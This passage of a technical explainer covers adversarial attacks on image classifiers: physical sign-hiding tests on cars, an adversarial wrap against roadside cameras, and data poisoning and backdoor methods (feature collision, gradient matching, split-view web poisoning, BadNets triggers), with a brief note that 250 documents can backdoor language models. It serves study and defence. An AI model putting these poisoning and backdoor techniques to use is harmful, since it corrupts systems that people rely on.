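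In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from the best-selling brands in the United States. They focused on hiding attacks, which try to stop the car from detecting a real sign. Two of the cars could recognize stop signs and three could recognize speed limit signs, including one that could do both, which gave five pairs of car and sign. They rebuilt three published attacks and designed each on two public detectors, which made 30 combinations across the five pairs. They tested each combination three times, driving at 5 miles per hour across an empty rooftop car park in bright sunlight.

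The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked all three times in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The same attacks had averaged 51.6% when transferred to other detectors in the original research. Both successful combinations involved the stop sign and the same car model, and none of the attacks hid a speed limit sign from that car.

Poor copies of the attacks are unlikely to explain the failures. The rebuilt versions succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time on the detectors they were designed for, close to the original figures or better. Published transfer rates poorly predicted which attack would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the two that succeeded had published rates of 18.9% and 46.1%.

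Each combination had only three drives. An attack that works 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row about once in 20 tries, so the study can't show that any particular car is safe from any particular attack. The overall pattern is much better supported, since the attacks failed in 84 of 90 drives. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023, but they count every car sold by the brands involved, which assumes that all of a brand's models behave alike.

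They suggest that the cars' memory of signs is one reason for the failures. In one experiment they showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still acted as though the sign were there. If a car remembers a sign after a single detection, a hiding attack must work the whole time the sign is detectable, while an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once.

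The difference can be very large. If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign and a hiding attack works 90% of the time at each, the sign stays hidden throughout about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). An appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each chance succeeds at least once about 65% of the time. Neighbouring video frames look alike, so the chances are not independent and the true gap would be smaller. Even so, when Wang and colleagues allowed for memory, some hiding attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access. The share of fooled frames, which Eykholt and colleagues counted, can therefore be a very poor measure of the effect on a car.

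Memory can't fully explain the resistance, though, because the one car model without it resisted every attack and the only model the attacks fooled had it. Differences between the cars' detectors and the public ones probably matter too, but the manufacturers' secrecy makes that hard to check.

Adding a second kind of sensor, as RAND recommends, should also make attacks harder, but it won't stop all of them. The 2026 clothing paper reports high success rates against detectors that combine visible and thermal cameras. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an attack on systems that combine cameras with laser scanners. The attack works by keeping the false laser data consistent with the camera images.

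### The wrapped car and the Flock camera

Flock Safety sells roadside cameras that many American police forces use to log passing vehicles. The company says its software can identify a vehicle by its make, model, colour, damage and decals as well as its number plate, according to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was A Car* (2026). On 7 August 2026, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas, the security researcher Bill Swearingen ran the first public test of a pattern meant to defeat such software. He and Donut Media, which makes car videos, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with the pattern and drove it past a Flock camera. Swearingen said the camera could see the car but did not classify it as one.

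The pattern came from noRecognition, a project that Swearingen had worked on for about a year. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), he said he had run about 31 million tests and produced patterns that could defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried, including some used in systems associated with Flock.

The 31 million tests were digital, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). Software searched for a pattern by repeatedly proposing one and checking it against a detector. The total shows how long the search ran, but gives little indication of how well the winning pattern will work against a camera that was not part of the search.

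No single pattern beat all 11 algorithms. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that he had beaten every model he tested, but was still looking for one pattern that works on many at once. These algorithms may also have little to do with cars. Hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a second-hand summary of the project's research, lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two face matchers. It reports that one detector, extracted from a commercial surveillance camera, missed the simulated person in 148 of 240 digital trials (61.7%). If that summary is right, "defeat" doesn't mean the software fails every time, even in simulation.

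Donut Media's video, released about three weeks after the conference, made the result look narrower. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras, If You Turn Your Car Into A Blindfold* reports that the camera was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. With the pattern covering the bodywork, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to make no difference. When the team covered the windows too, the camera did not trigger.

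Covering the windows added more of the pattern and also hid a feature that most cars have. To separate these effects, the team would have needed to cover the same car, windows included, in plain vinyl or a random design of similar colours. If the camera had missed that car as well, the optimised pattern would explain little of the result. Carscoops mentions no such comparison.

The result also depends on the decision threshold. Swearingen said that the camera saves a photograph only when its confidence that the image contains a car is at least 75%. Carscoops gives no confidence figure for the final run, so the camera's confidence may have been just below the threshold or far below it. If it was just below, an operator could detect the car by lowering the threshold slightly, but this would also produce more false positives.

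The same threshold affects what a person could recover afterwards. Bitdefender, a security company, wrote that somebody watching the video would still see a car. That holds for a camera that records continuously, but if a Flock camera saves nothing below 75%, there may be no picture to look at.

Flock could settle several of these points from its own records, including the confidence score on each pass, but the Carscoops article includes no response from the company. The only evidence for the threshold is therefore Swearingen's own account, and he has a commercial interest in the result. His crowdfunding campaign for patterned clothing had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*.

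One successful drive shows that a camera can miss a car covered in this way, but not how often that happens. A wrap that works on one drive in five has a 20% chance of passing a single test. To show with 95% confidence that it works at least 90% of the time, the team would need 29 successes in a row, and the result would apply only to the conditions tested. Another camera, a different angle, darkness or a software update could change the result. Swearingen also doesn't publish his strongest patterns, so that camera operators can't train their models on them, which makes the patterns harder for others to check.

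Simon Weckert, an artist in Berlin, has made a similar but more careful claim about a patterned shirt he designed. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes holding up the shirt in front of a camera running YOLO. The box marked "PERSON" disappeared, and came back when he moved the shirt away. Weckert made the shirt in response to police cameras at a Berlin subway stop, but he says he can't promise it works on them, because the police have not disclosed which software they use. He expects to need a new pattern for each new version of YOLO.

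### Which tricks count as adversarial

Only some of the ways people make a camera system fail exploit the same weakness as adversarial perturbations. In those cases, somebody has usually chosen the change for its effect on the model, and a careful person given the same image would still answer correctly.

The stop sign with stickers passes both tests. Its pattern is plainly visible, but it does not fool people, and the correct label is still "stop". Small changes are convenient in digital experiments because they guarantee that the correct label stays the same. A physical attacker can keep the label the same in other ways, so the definition does not require the change to be invisible.

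A number plate under an opaque cover fails the second test. The characters are missing from the image, so a person couldn't read them either, and no improvement to the model would recover them. The driver has evaded the system without attacking its classifier. A clear sticker that Carscoops attributes to the journalist Benn Jordan does count as adversarial, because people can still read the plate but the software can't.

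Reflective plate covers, which FOX 5 Atlanta's *Flock fear* says drivers have discussed online, are harder to categorize as attacks on the sensor or the classifier. The classifier should be compared with a person looking at the camera's image, not one standing behind the car, who might read the plate easily while the camera records only glare. If a person looking at the image would see only glare too, the cover has interfered with the sensor, and a better classifier wouldn't help. If the characters are faint but still legible in the image, the classifier is at fault.

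Intent can also determine whether a failure counts as an attack. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which researchers reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and a classifier classified it as 80 km/h. If the same light had come from a shop window by accident, the error would be a failure of corruption robustness, which means accuracy under unplanned damage to images.

At a passport gate, someone may hold up a printed photograph of the passport's owner. This is a type of presentation attack, which means showing a biometric sensor something meant to mislead it. The face matcher correctly finds the same person in the print and the passport photograph, but the gate fails to detect that the person isn't there. An ordinary print is therefore not an adversarial perturbation, even though it is an attack on the gate.

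Many gates have a separate classifier that decides whether a face is live. Testers measure the share of fakes it accepts and the share of real travellers it rejects. A pattern on the print would be adversarial if an attacker optimised it to make this classifier classify the face as live. Patterned glasses that make a matcher identify the wearer as someone else are both a presentation attack and an adversarial one.

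A morphing attack happens earlier, when someone applies for the passport. Two people blend their faces into one photograph, and one of them submits it. Suppose a gate accepts any similarity score above 0.6. The two people might score 0.2 against each other but each score 0.7 against the blend, so both could travel on the same passport. A live-face check doesn't help, because each traveller is physically present. A passport office can prevent this by taking the photograph itself.

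An ordinary morph doesn't fit the second question well, because the photograph resembles both people and an officer comparing faces might accept either. The matcher detects a real similarity, and the deception is the claim that the photograph shows one person, so an ordinary morph is better classed as document fraud than as an adversarial perturbation. That changes if the attacker adjusts the blend against a face matcher until the software accepts a traveller whom a careful officer would turn away.

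## Data poisoning

An attacker who can't alter the images a classifier will receive may still be able to alter the images it learns from. The developer's own training procedure then turns those changes into different weights, so the attacker faces one optimisation problem with another inside it:

choose changes Δ that minimise A(θ(Δ))

where θ(Δ) = the weights that minimise the training loss on the changed data

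A is the attacker's loss, which is low when the trained classifier does what the attacker wants. The second line is ordinary training, which the developer runs without knowing about Δ. Besides capping the poisoned share of the training set, the threat model often sets a perturbation budget ε for each altered image.

The nesting makes the problem hard because, to find the exact effect of changing one training pixel, the attacker would have to work out how the change alters every later step of training. Cinà and colleagues describe how researchers solved this for support vector machines, an older and simpler kind of classifier. An exact solution is impractical for large neural networks, so real attacks use approximations.

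The choice of A separates two kinds of attack. An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the classifier's loss on ordinary images, so that it performs worse overall. A targeted attack aims to make the classifier give one chosen image a particular wrong label while handling other images as before. A backdoor extends this to any image that carries a trigger. A dishonest contractor has little use for an indiscriminate attack, because the customer would notice the low accuracy when checking the model. Cinà and colleagues mention one exception, "sponge" poisoning, which makes the model slower instead of less accurate.

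### A worked example

Suppose a classifier measures one feature of each image. It learns from 100 images of class A, which average 2 on this feature, and 100 of class B, which average 8. It sets its threshold halfway between the averages, at 5, and labels anything below that as A.

An attacker adds ten images with a value of 20, all labelled A. The average for class A becomes (100 × 2 + 10 × 20) / 110 ≈ 3.64, and the threshold moves to (3.64 + 8) / 2 ≈ 5.82. The classifier now labels images with values between 5 and 5.82 as A instead of B, which is wrong for images of class B but correct for images of class A.

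The damage therefore falls entirely on class B. If the values in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, the error rate for B rises from 2.3% to 7.3%, while the error rate for A falls from 2.3% to 0.5%. Overall accuracy drops only from 97.7% to 96.1%, which a developer could easily attribute to chance.

The same trick can target a single image. Six added images are enough to make the classifier mislabel a B image with a value of 5.5, while a B image at 7 would take 29. Attackers who can choose their target need fewer added images if they pick one that is already hard to classify.

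Anyone who plotted the data would notice ten images at 20. The attacker could instead add typical images of class B, with values of 8, and label them A. The attacker would need 38 of these to move the threshold as far.

### Label flipping

Those 38 pictures are ordinary images with wrong labels. An attacker who only changes labels is carrying out a label-flipping attack, the simplest kind of poisoning.

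Randomly flipping labels does relatively little harm. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained small classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits and gave a random wrong label to 20% of them. The accuracy of logistic regression, a linear classifier, fell from 90.1% to 83.0%. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point. One reason is that the errors are spread across nine wrong labels, so each appears on only about 2% of the images of a given digit, while 80% still have the right label.

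An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do much more damage with far fewer flips. Finding the most damaging set of labels is computationally intractable, but targeting one class is an effective shortcut. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) tested this on a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound. Changing 48 labels (0.5% of the training set) from "truck" to "car" caused the classifier to label 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

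The same arithmetic applies to images. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, so a complete failure on trucks could lower overall accuracy by at most about three points. The rarer a class is, the less its failure lowers overall accuracy, and weapons in baggage scans are very rare. An auditor can expose this attack by reporting accuracy for each class, provided the test set contains enough examples of the rare ones.

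### Clean-label poisoning by feature collision

People checking the labels will catch many flipped ones. Clean-label poisoning evades this check by changing only the pixels, so slightly that a person would still agree with the label. The attacker doesn't need access to the labelling process, and could post the images online and wait for somebody to collect them.

Human inspection is a poor defence. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected the results of 16 attacks. They missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were unchanged.

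Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced a method called feature collision. It suits developers who download a trained network, freeze most of it, and train only the last layer for their own task. The frozen part, written f, converts each picture into a list of numerical features. Suppose the attacker wants a particular photograph of a fish, the target t, to get the label "dog". The attacker takes a real photograph of a dog, the base b, and computes a poison p:

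p = the image x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls the poison's features towards the fish's. The second keeps its pixels close to the dog's, and β sets the balance between the two terms. A person sees a dog and labels the image "dog". Training then shifts the last layer's boundary to put the poison on the dog side, and the fish ends up there too because its features are nearly the same.

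Shafahi and colleagues added one poisoned image to a training set of 1,800 dog and fish images, so the attacker controlled about 0.06% of the data. They repeated the experiment with 1,099 different targets, and the attack succeeded every time. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. Conditions were unusually favourable to the attacker because the last layer had more weights than there were training images, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that a 100% success rate isn't possible in general.

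Feature collision is much less effective when the developer retrains the whole network, because the early layers learn to distinguish the poison from the target and their features no longer collide. A single poison image failed in this setting, so Shafahi and colleagues used 50, made from different base images, and blended the target into each at up to 30% opacity. On CIFAR-10, where 50 images are 0.1% of the training set, the network labelled a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. In a similar test with aeroplanes, the attack worked on 70% of the images that the network had classified with the least confidence, compared with 53% of random ones.

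### Gradient matching

Networks trained from random starting weights are harder still to poison, because the attacker doesn't know which features they will learn. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first clean-label attack that worked on them. The attack approximates the nested problem by simulating a few steps of training, which takes a lot of computation.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a cheaper approximation. If the attacker could simply put the target image into the training set with the wrong label, the network would learn that label. At each training step, the mislabelled image would contribute a gradient, g_t, that pushed the weights in the direction the attacker wants. The attacker can't add that image, but can alter other, correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient, g_p, points the same way:

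minimise 1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ × ‖g_p‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the gradients stay aligned, each step the developer takes to fit the altered images also trains the network to give the target the wrong label.

The attacker starts with a network trained on clean data and picks some training images from the class that the target should be mistaken for. The attacker gives each image a random change within the budget, then adjusts the changes for 250 steps to align the gradients. The attacker does this from eight starting points and keeps the best result.

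A poisoning attack also has to allow for data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping and mirroring images during training. Geiping and colleagues had a success rate of 32.5% on CIFAR-10 when they ignored augmentation, and 91.3% when they simulated it while making the poisoned images. Attackers who design physical patches simulate camera angles for the same reason.

On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 80% of the time by altering 0.05% of the training images, each by at most 8 levels per pixel value. Generating the poisons took less than four hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days or more for MetaPoison. The 80% figure is rough because it is based on only ten target images.

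Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned copy of ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a classifier without revealing how. This time they changed 0.1% of the images, altering pixel values by up to 32 levels. The classifier ranked the label they wanted first in one of five runs and in the top five in all of them. The attack had some effect on a system whose workings the attacker can't see, but the test used a single target and a generous limit on changes to the images.

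### How much depends on the experiment

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) argue in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that published success rates misrepresent the danger. When they reproduced the feature collision attack in roughly its original setting, it worked 92% of the time. Ordinary data augmentation cut this to 51%. When they instead left the training unchanged and mirrored the target image before classification, the attack worked only 7% of the time.

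They then tested several attacks under the same conditions, with 1% of the training images altered by at most 8 levels. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for three of these attacks. Bullseye polytope refines feature collision by surrounding the target's features with those of several poisons.

| Attack | Whole network trained from scratch | Last layer only, network known to attacker | Last layer only, network unknown |
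|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.3% | 22% | 7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 2.3% | 85% | 8.5% |
| Gradient matching | 26% | not tested | not tested |

These results largely support the objection for the older attacks, which work only if the attacker knows the network and the developer leaves most of it frozen. But many organisations fine-tune well-known public networks, so these conditions are plausible.

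Gradient matching succeeds more often. In their own run of the benchmark, Geiping and colleagues reached a success rate of 29.7%, which rose to 40.7% when they designed the poisons on six networks of three different types. Most of the gain came from one type, on which the rate rose from 8% to 35%. An attacker who doesn't know which network the developer will use can partly compensate by designing the poisons on several networks.

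The result with the mirrored target is harder to rebut, although Schwarzschild and colleagues ran that test only on the older attacks. It suggests that a targeted attack is most dangerous when the attacker knows exactly which image the classifier will receive. An attacker who uploads a passport photograph knows this, but one who walks past a street camera does not. Geiping and colleagues motivate their attack with the example of a suitcase that the attacker wants a security system to classify as safe, but the attacker would have to predict what the scan will look like.

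A developer can also screen the data before training. Han and colleagues' method found at least 480 of 500 clean-label poisons in tests on CIFAR-10. It needs a small set of images that experts have already confirmed as clean or poisoned.

### Poisoning datasets collected from the web

All these experiments assume that the attacker's images get into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) investigates whether an outsider could put them there.

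LAION-400M is a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures that people use to train models such as CLIP. Because of copyright and storage, its maintainers publish only a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some of the domain names on the list have since expired. Anyone who buys one can put a different picture at the old address, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards will get the new picture with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

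"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that $60 would buy enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, about 40,000, for a year. The older a dataset is, the more of its domains have expired. Expired domains hosted 0.7% of the images in LAION-400M, but 4.5% in FaceScrub and 6.5% in PubFig, two collections of celebrity faces from the early 2010s. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.6% of FaceScrub.

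To check whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

An attacker who buys a domain can't change the captions, which makes the attack harder, but can choose domains whose pictures already have useful captions. To get a target labelled "basketball", the attacker would buy domains with pictures whose captions mention basketball and replace those pictures with versions of the target. Carlini and colleagues simulated this attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total. The model they trained gave the target the chosen label 60% of the time. In a similar test, they got a filter for sexual content to flag a harmless picture more than 90% of the time.

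"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" describes an attack on datasets built from Wikipedia, which publishes copies of all its articles on a predictable schedule. If an attacker makes a malicious edit just before an article is copied, the edit stays in that copy permanently, even if volunteers undo it on the live site minutes later. The paper estimates that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5% of English articles, before allowing for bans and limits on editing. This is mainly a danger to language models, but some image datasets include pictures from Wikipedia.

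### Number or share

These attacks poison a far smaller share of the data than the 0.05% to 1% that clean-label attacks need against ordinary classifiers. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) describes an attack that used an even smaller share. Carlini and Terzis added copies of a target image to a set of 3 million captioned pictures, with captions that described something else. With just three such pairs, 0.0001% of the data, 40% of the models they trained classified the target as the chosen class out of 1,000. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower overall accuracy.

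This works partly because nobody checks the captions, so the attacker can use the target image itself instead of disguising the poison. The attack is label flipping, with captions in place of labels. It also works because large networks can memorise individual examples. The threshold classifier in the worked example can't, since it uses only averages. With ten times as much clean data, the same ten poisoned images would have moved its threshold by 0.09 instead of 0.82.

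It is an open question whether more clean data also protects large networks. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, concludes that the number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their share of the training data. It cites a finding that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. For models trained on images and captions, *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) found that the success of an attack that tampers with the text levelled off at 35 poisoned examples per target image, which is consistent with the survey's conclusion.

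Carlini and Terzis's results fit it less well. On a dataset of 15 million pictures, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded only 20% of the time, half as often as three pairs in a smaller dataset. The two datasets differ in more than size, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that clean data still dilutes poison to some extent. An auditor should ask for both the number and the share of poisoned examples, because a test that poisons 1% of a small dataset is weak evidence of what a few hundred poisoned images would do in a very large one.

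### What has changed since 2023

Split-view poisoning has a simple technical fix. The maintainers can publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if even one pixel does, and users can discard any download that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, maintainers published hashes for six of the ten datasets, including LAION-400M. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to the most popular download tool.

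Checking images against their original hashes discards many harmless ones, because websites change pictures for ordinary reasons such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a user who turns on checking would be left with a third of the dataset. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but an attacker could design poisoned images that pass the check.

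Adoption has also been uneven, and three large datasets released after the warning came without hashes. Hashes can't detect images that were already poisoned when the maintainers first collected them, and they don't help models trained before the fix.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Schwarzschild and colleagues cite a survey of 28 organisations that ranked poisoning as their greatest concern among attacks on machine learning, but there is much less evidence that anyone has poisoned an image classifier in use.

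Cinà and colleagues say that poisoning already happens in practice, and give examples besides the mislabelled ovens in Google's image search. Microsoft's Tay and chatbots in China and South Korea learned offensive statements from their users, and people have manipulated search engine suggestions. These cases show that the public will feed bad data to a system that learns from it. But none of them involves an image classifier that learned to mislabel pictures, and the chatbot users didn't need the mathematics above.

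Carlini and colleagues looked for split-view poisoning in two datasets by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In the smaller dataset they found one case, where the new owner was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M they found nothing malicious, although they could inspect only a few thousand of the more than 4 million domains with altered images. As of 2023, they knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

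An absence of known cases is weaker evidence that poisoning is rare than it would be for most crimes. A targeted attack leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged and affects one image, so the operator of a poisoned classifier would probably see a single odd mistake and have no reason to look further. However, an attacker who wants to get past a camera has easier options, such as a printed pattern or a covered number plate, which don't require getting images into the training data months in advance. Poisoning makes more sense for someone who can't alter the image when the classifier is used, or who wants an error that persists in every model trained on the same data.

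## Backdoors planted through training data

Most targeted poisoning works on a single image, which the attacker has to choose before training. With a backdoor, the attacker teaches the classifier to react to a trigger, such as a yellow sticker, and can later add the trigger to any suitable image.

### Two measures of a backdoor

Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, describe a backdoor with two measures. One is clean accuracy, and the other is the attack success rate:

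attack success rate = share of triggered test images for which f(T(x)) = t

Here x is an unaltered test image, f is the classifier, T adds the trigger and t is the label the attacker wants. The attacker needs both numbers to be high, because people won't use a classifier with poor clean accuracy and a trigger that rarely works is of little use.

The attack success rate should exclude images that already belong to class t. Otherwise, with ten equally common classes, a clean classifier that is 95% accurate and unaffected by the trigger would score about 9.5% just by labelling those images correctly.

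An ordinary test set measures only clean accuracy. If none of its 10,000 images has the yellow sticker that triggers the backdoor, a backdoored classifier can give the same answers as one without the backdoor. Adding more images of the same kind only makes the estimate of clean accuracy more precise. Even if five images had the sticker by chance and the classifier got all five wrong, accuracy would fall by 0.05 percentage points, which is well within the margin of error of about 0.43 points for a classifier that is 95% accurate.

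### How BadNets works

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, introduced the basic method:

1. The attacker copies a random share of the training images.
2. The attacker stamps the same pattern on every copy.
3. The attacker gives each copy the label they want the trigger to produce.
4. The network trains on the originals and the copies together.
5. Once the network is in use, the attacker shows it an image with the pattern.

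"BadNets" first tests a backdoor on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. That pixel is dark in all the ordinary images, which helps explain why the attack reduces accuracy on them so little. In a linear classifier, a pixel with a value of zero adds nothing to the score, whatever its weight, so changing that pixel's weight doesn't affect ordinary images. If every training image with the trigger is labeled "5", training will raise the pixel's weight for "5". With a weight of 20, a bright pixel with a value of 1 adds 20 to the score for "5", which is enough to overcome another digit's lead of 10.

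Gu and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways of mislabelling one digit as another. In every case, at least 99.9% of triggered digits got the attacker's label, and the error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a harder version, the trigger had to make the network label each digit as the next one up, so the network had to recognise both the digit and the trigger. This attack succeeded more than 99% of the time.

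These experiments represent a dishonest contractor better than a stranger who uploads images, because the attackers controlled the training and sometimes had to adjust its settings. They also used a lot of poison. The reported successes included attacks in which stamped images made up "only 10%" of the training set. Later work showed that an attacker needs neither control of the training nor that much poison. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, tested the same kind of attack on CIFAR-10 with an attacker who could change only the data. Poisoning 0.5% of the training set, or 250 images, gave an attack success rate of 100%.

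### The traffic-sign experiment

Gu and colleagues then trained an object detector on 8,612 images of American traffic signs to sort the signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They used three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note, to make the detector classify stop signs as speed limits.

| Trigger | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits |
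|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest detector) | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The average accuracy does not show the drop in accuracy on speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class. With the bomb trigger, the backdoored detector's accuracy on these signs was 12 points lower than the honest detector's. A buyer might notice this by comparing the two detectors, but without an honest one would probably conclude that the detector is just weak on speed-limit signs.

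A sticker might cause errors just by covering part of a sign, but the training caused most of the errors in another version of the attack, where the trigger produced a random wrong label. The backdoored detector classified only 1.3% of triggered signs correctly, while a detector without the backdoor classified 82.0% correctly with the same trigger on them.

The researchers also put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. They tested only one sign, but the result shows an advantage of backdoors over adversarial stickers, which are designed to fool classifiers that haven't been tampered with. With a backdoor, the attacker can choose a convenient object first and then train the network to react to it.

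To find out whether a backdoor survives retraining, Gu and colleagues adapted a backdoored detector of American traffic signs to Swedish ones. They kept its early layers and retrained the last three on clean Swedish images, as a buyer might. The new detector was 74.9% accurate on ordinary signs, slightly better than the 72.7% for a detector adapted from a clean network. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other detector, so the backdoor still caused errors, but far fewer than before retraining.

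An attacker can strengthen a backdoor by amplifying the neurons that respond to the trigger before handing over the network. Multiplying their input weights by 20 cut accuracy to 45.1% on triggered Swedish signs, but also to 68.3% on ordinary signs, which makes the detector less attractive to a buyer.

### How triggers developed

Anyone who looks through the training data may notice the same square on hundreds of pictures. Later researchers made triggers fainter, varied them from image to image, or used things that belong in a photograph. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, describe many of these triggers with one formula, which applies to each pixel value:

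new value = (1 − m) × old value + m × trigger value

For a patch, m is 1 inside a small area and 0 everywhere else. For a blended trigger, m is a small number across the whole picture, at most 0.2 in the attack they describe. If m is 0.2 and the trigger value is 200, a pixel value of 100 becomes 120. Other triggers imitate a reflection in glass, add faint stripes or bend the picture slightly.

Style triggers change the look of the whole picture, for example by giving it a sepia tint. Image-specific triggers use a different pattern for each picture, often generated by a second neural network, so a pattern copied from one picture to another may not activate the backdoor.

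A trigger can also be an everyday object, such as sunglasses or a T-shirt, so the attacker doesn't need to edit any images once the classifier is in use. Abbasi and colleagues note that such objects can work very well but are sensitive to placement, camera angle and image quality. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a backdoored face recognition model whose trigger is a combination of two particular people in the same picture.

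*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes triggers that work only on certain classes of object, in certain positions in the image or in certain colours. To make a trigger work on only one class, the programme's staff also put it on training images of other classes and left those images correctly labelled. An auditor who tested the correct trigger, such as a red polygon, on the wrong kind of sign would therefore see nothing unusual.

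Most of these attacks use wrong labels. Clean-label backdoors instead put the trigger on images that already belong to the target class. Attackers often distort these images slightly so that the trigger is easier for the network to learn than the object. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (Yasur, Lederer and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 methods of this general kind.

### Sixteen backdoors in one network

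Researchers usually test one trigger at a time on their own network, which makes success rates hard to compare. A 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on trustworthy machine learning, used a single ImageNet network with 16 backdoors. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) lists all 16, and the TrojAI report reproduces the list.

| Type of trigger | Attack success rates | Average |
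|---|---|---|
| Patch added to the picture | Green star 98.0%, smiley emoji 95.8%, clownfish 93.3%, strawberry 92.0% | 94.8% |
| Style of the whole picture | Elephant skin 100%, jaguar 98.1%, jellybeans 96.0%, wood grain 82.0% | 94.0% |
| Object already in the photograph | Donut 42.8%, potted plant 40.0%, apple 38.7%, sandwich 37.2%, carrot 32.2%, fork 30.8%, spoon 24.2%, chair 17.6% | 32.9% |

Each trigger had its own target label. The smiley emoji made the network label any picture a bullfrog, while the green star worked only on pictures of wallets, which the network labeled orangutans. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), which describes how the network was made, gives a poisoning rate of only one in every 3,000 source images for the style triggers. These worked about as well as patches, but people found them much harder to identify, even with the tools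 that competitors built for identifying them.

The natural objects probably did worse because they vary so much. The green star looks the same every time, while forks differ in size and angle and may be half hidden under food. The researchers also used software to find photographs containing each object, and any mistakes in that search would have weakened the link between object and label.

A backdoor with a low success rate can still do harm. If an attacker can try the chair trigger ten times, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 86%. Reese and colleagues point out that such an attack may be enough when many people use a model or when the trigger appears often in its inputs.

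Ordinary test sets usually contain no triggers, but they can when the trigger is an everyday object. Suppose 50 of 10,000 test photographs include a fork, the trigger for the label "cicada". At a success rate of 30.8%, the network would label about 15 of them "cicada". That would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.15 percentage points, too little to reveal the backdoor. But an auditor who looked through the pictures wrongly labelled "cicada" might notice that many showed dinner tables.

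### An image-specific attack from 2026

The attack that Wang, Li and Wong introduced, also called DSA, generates a different trigger for each image and changes no pixel value by more than 4 levels. It follows from a calculation about what an ideal classifier would learn from poisoned data. Take a region of image space in which no ordinary image belongs to the target class. For an image there, the classifier's probability for the attacker's label is:

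ρq / ((1 − ρ)p + ρq)

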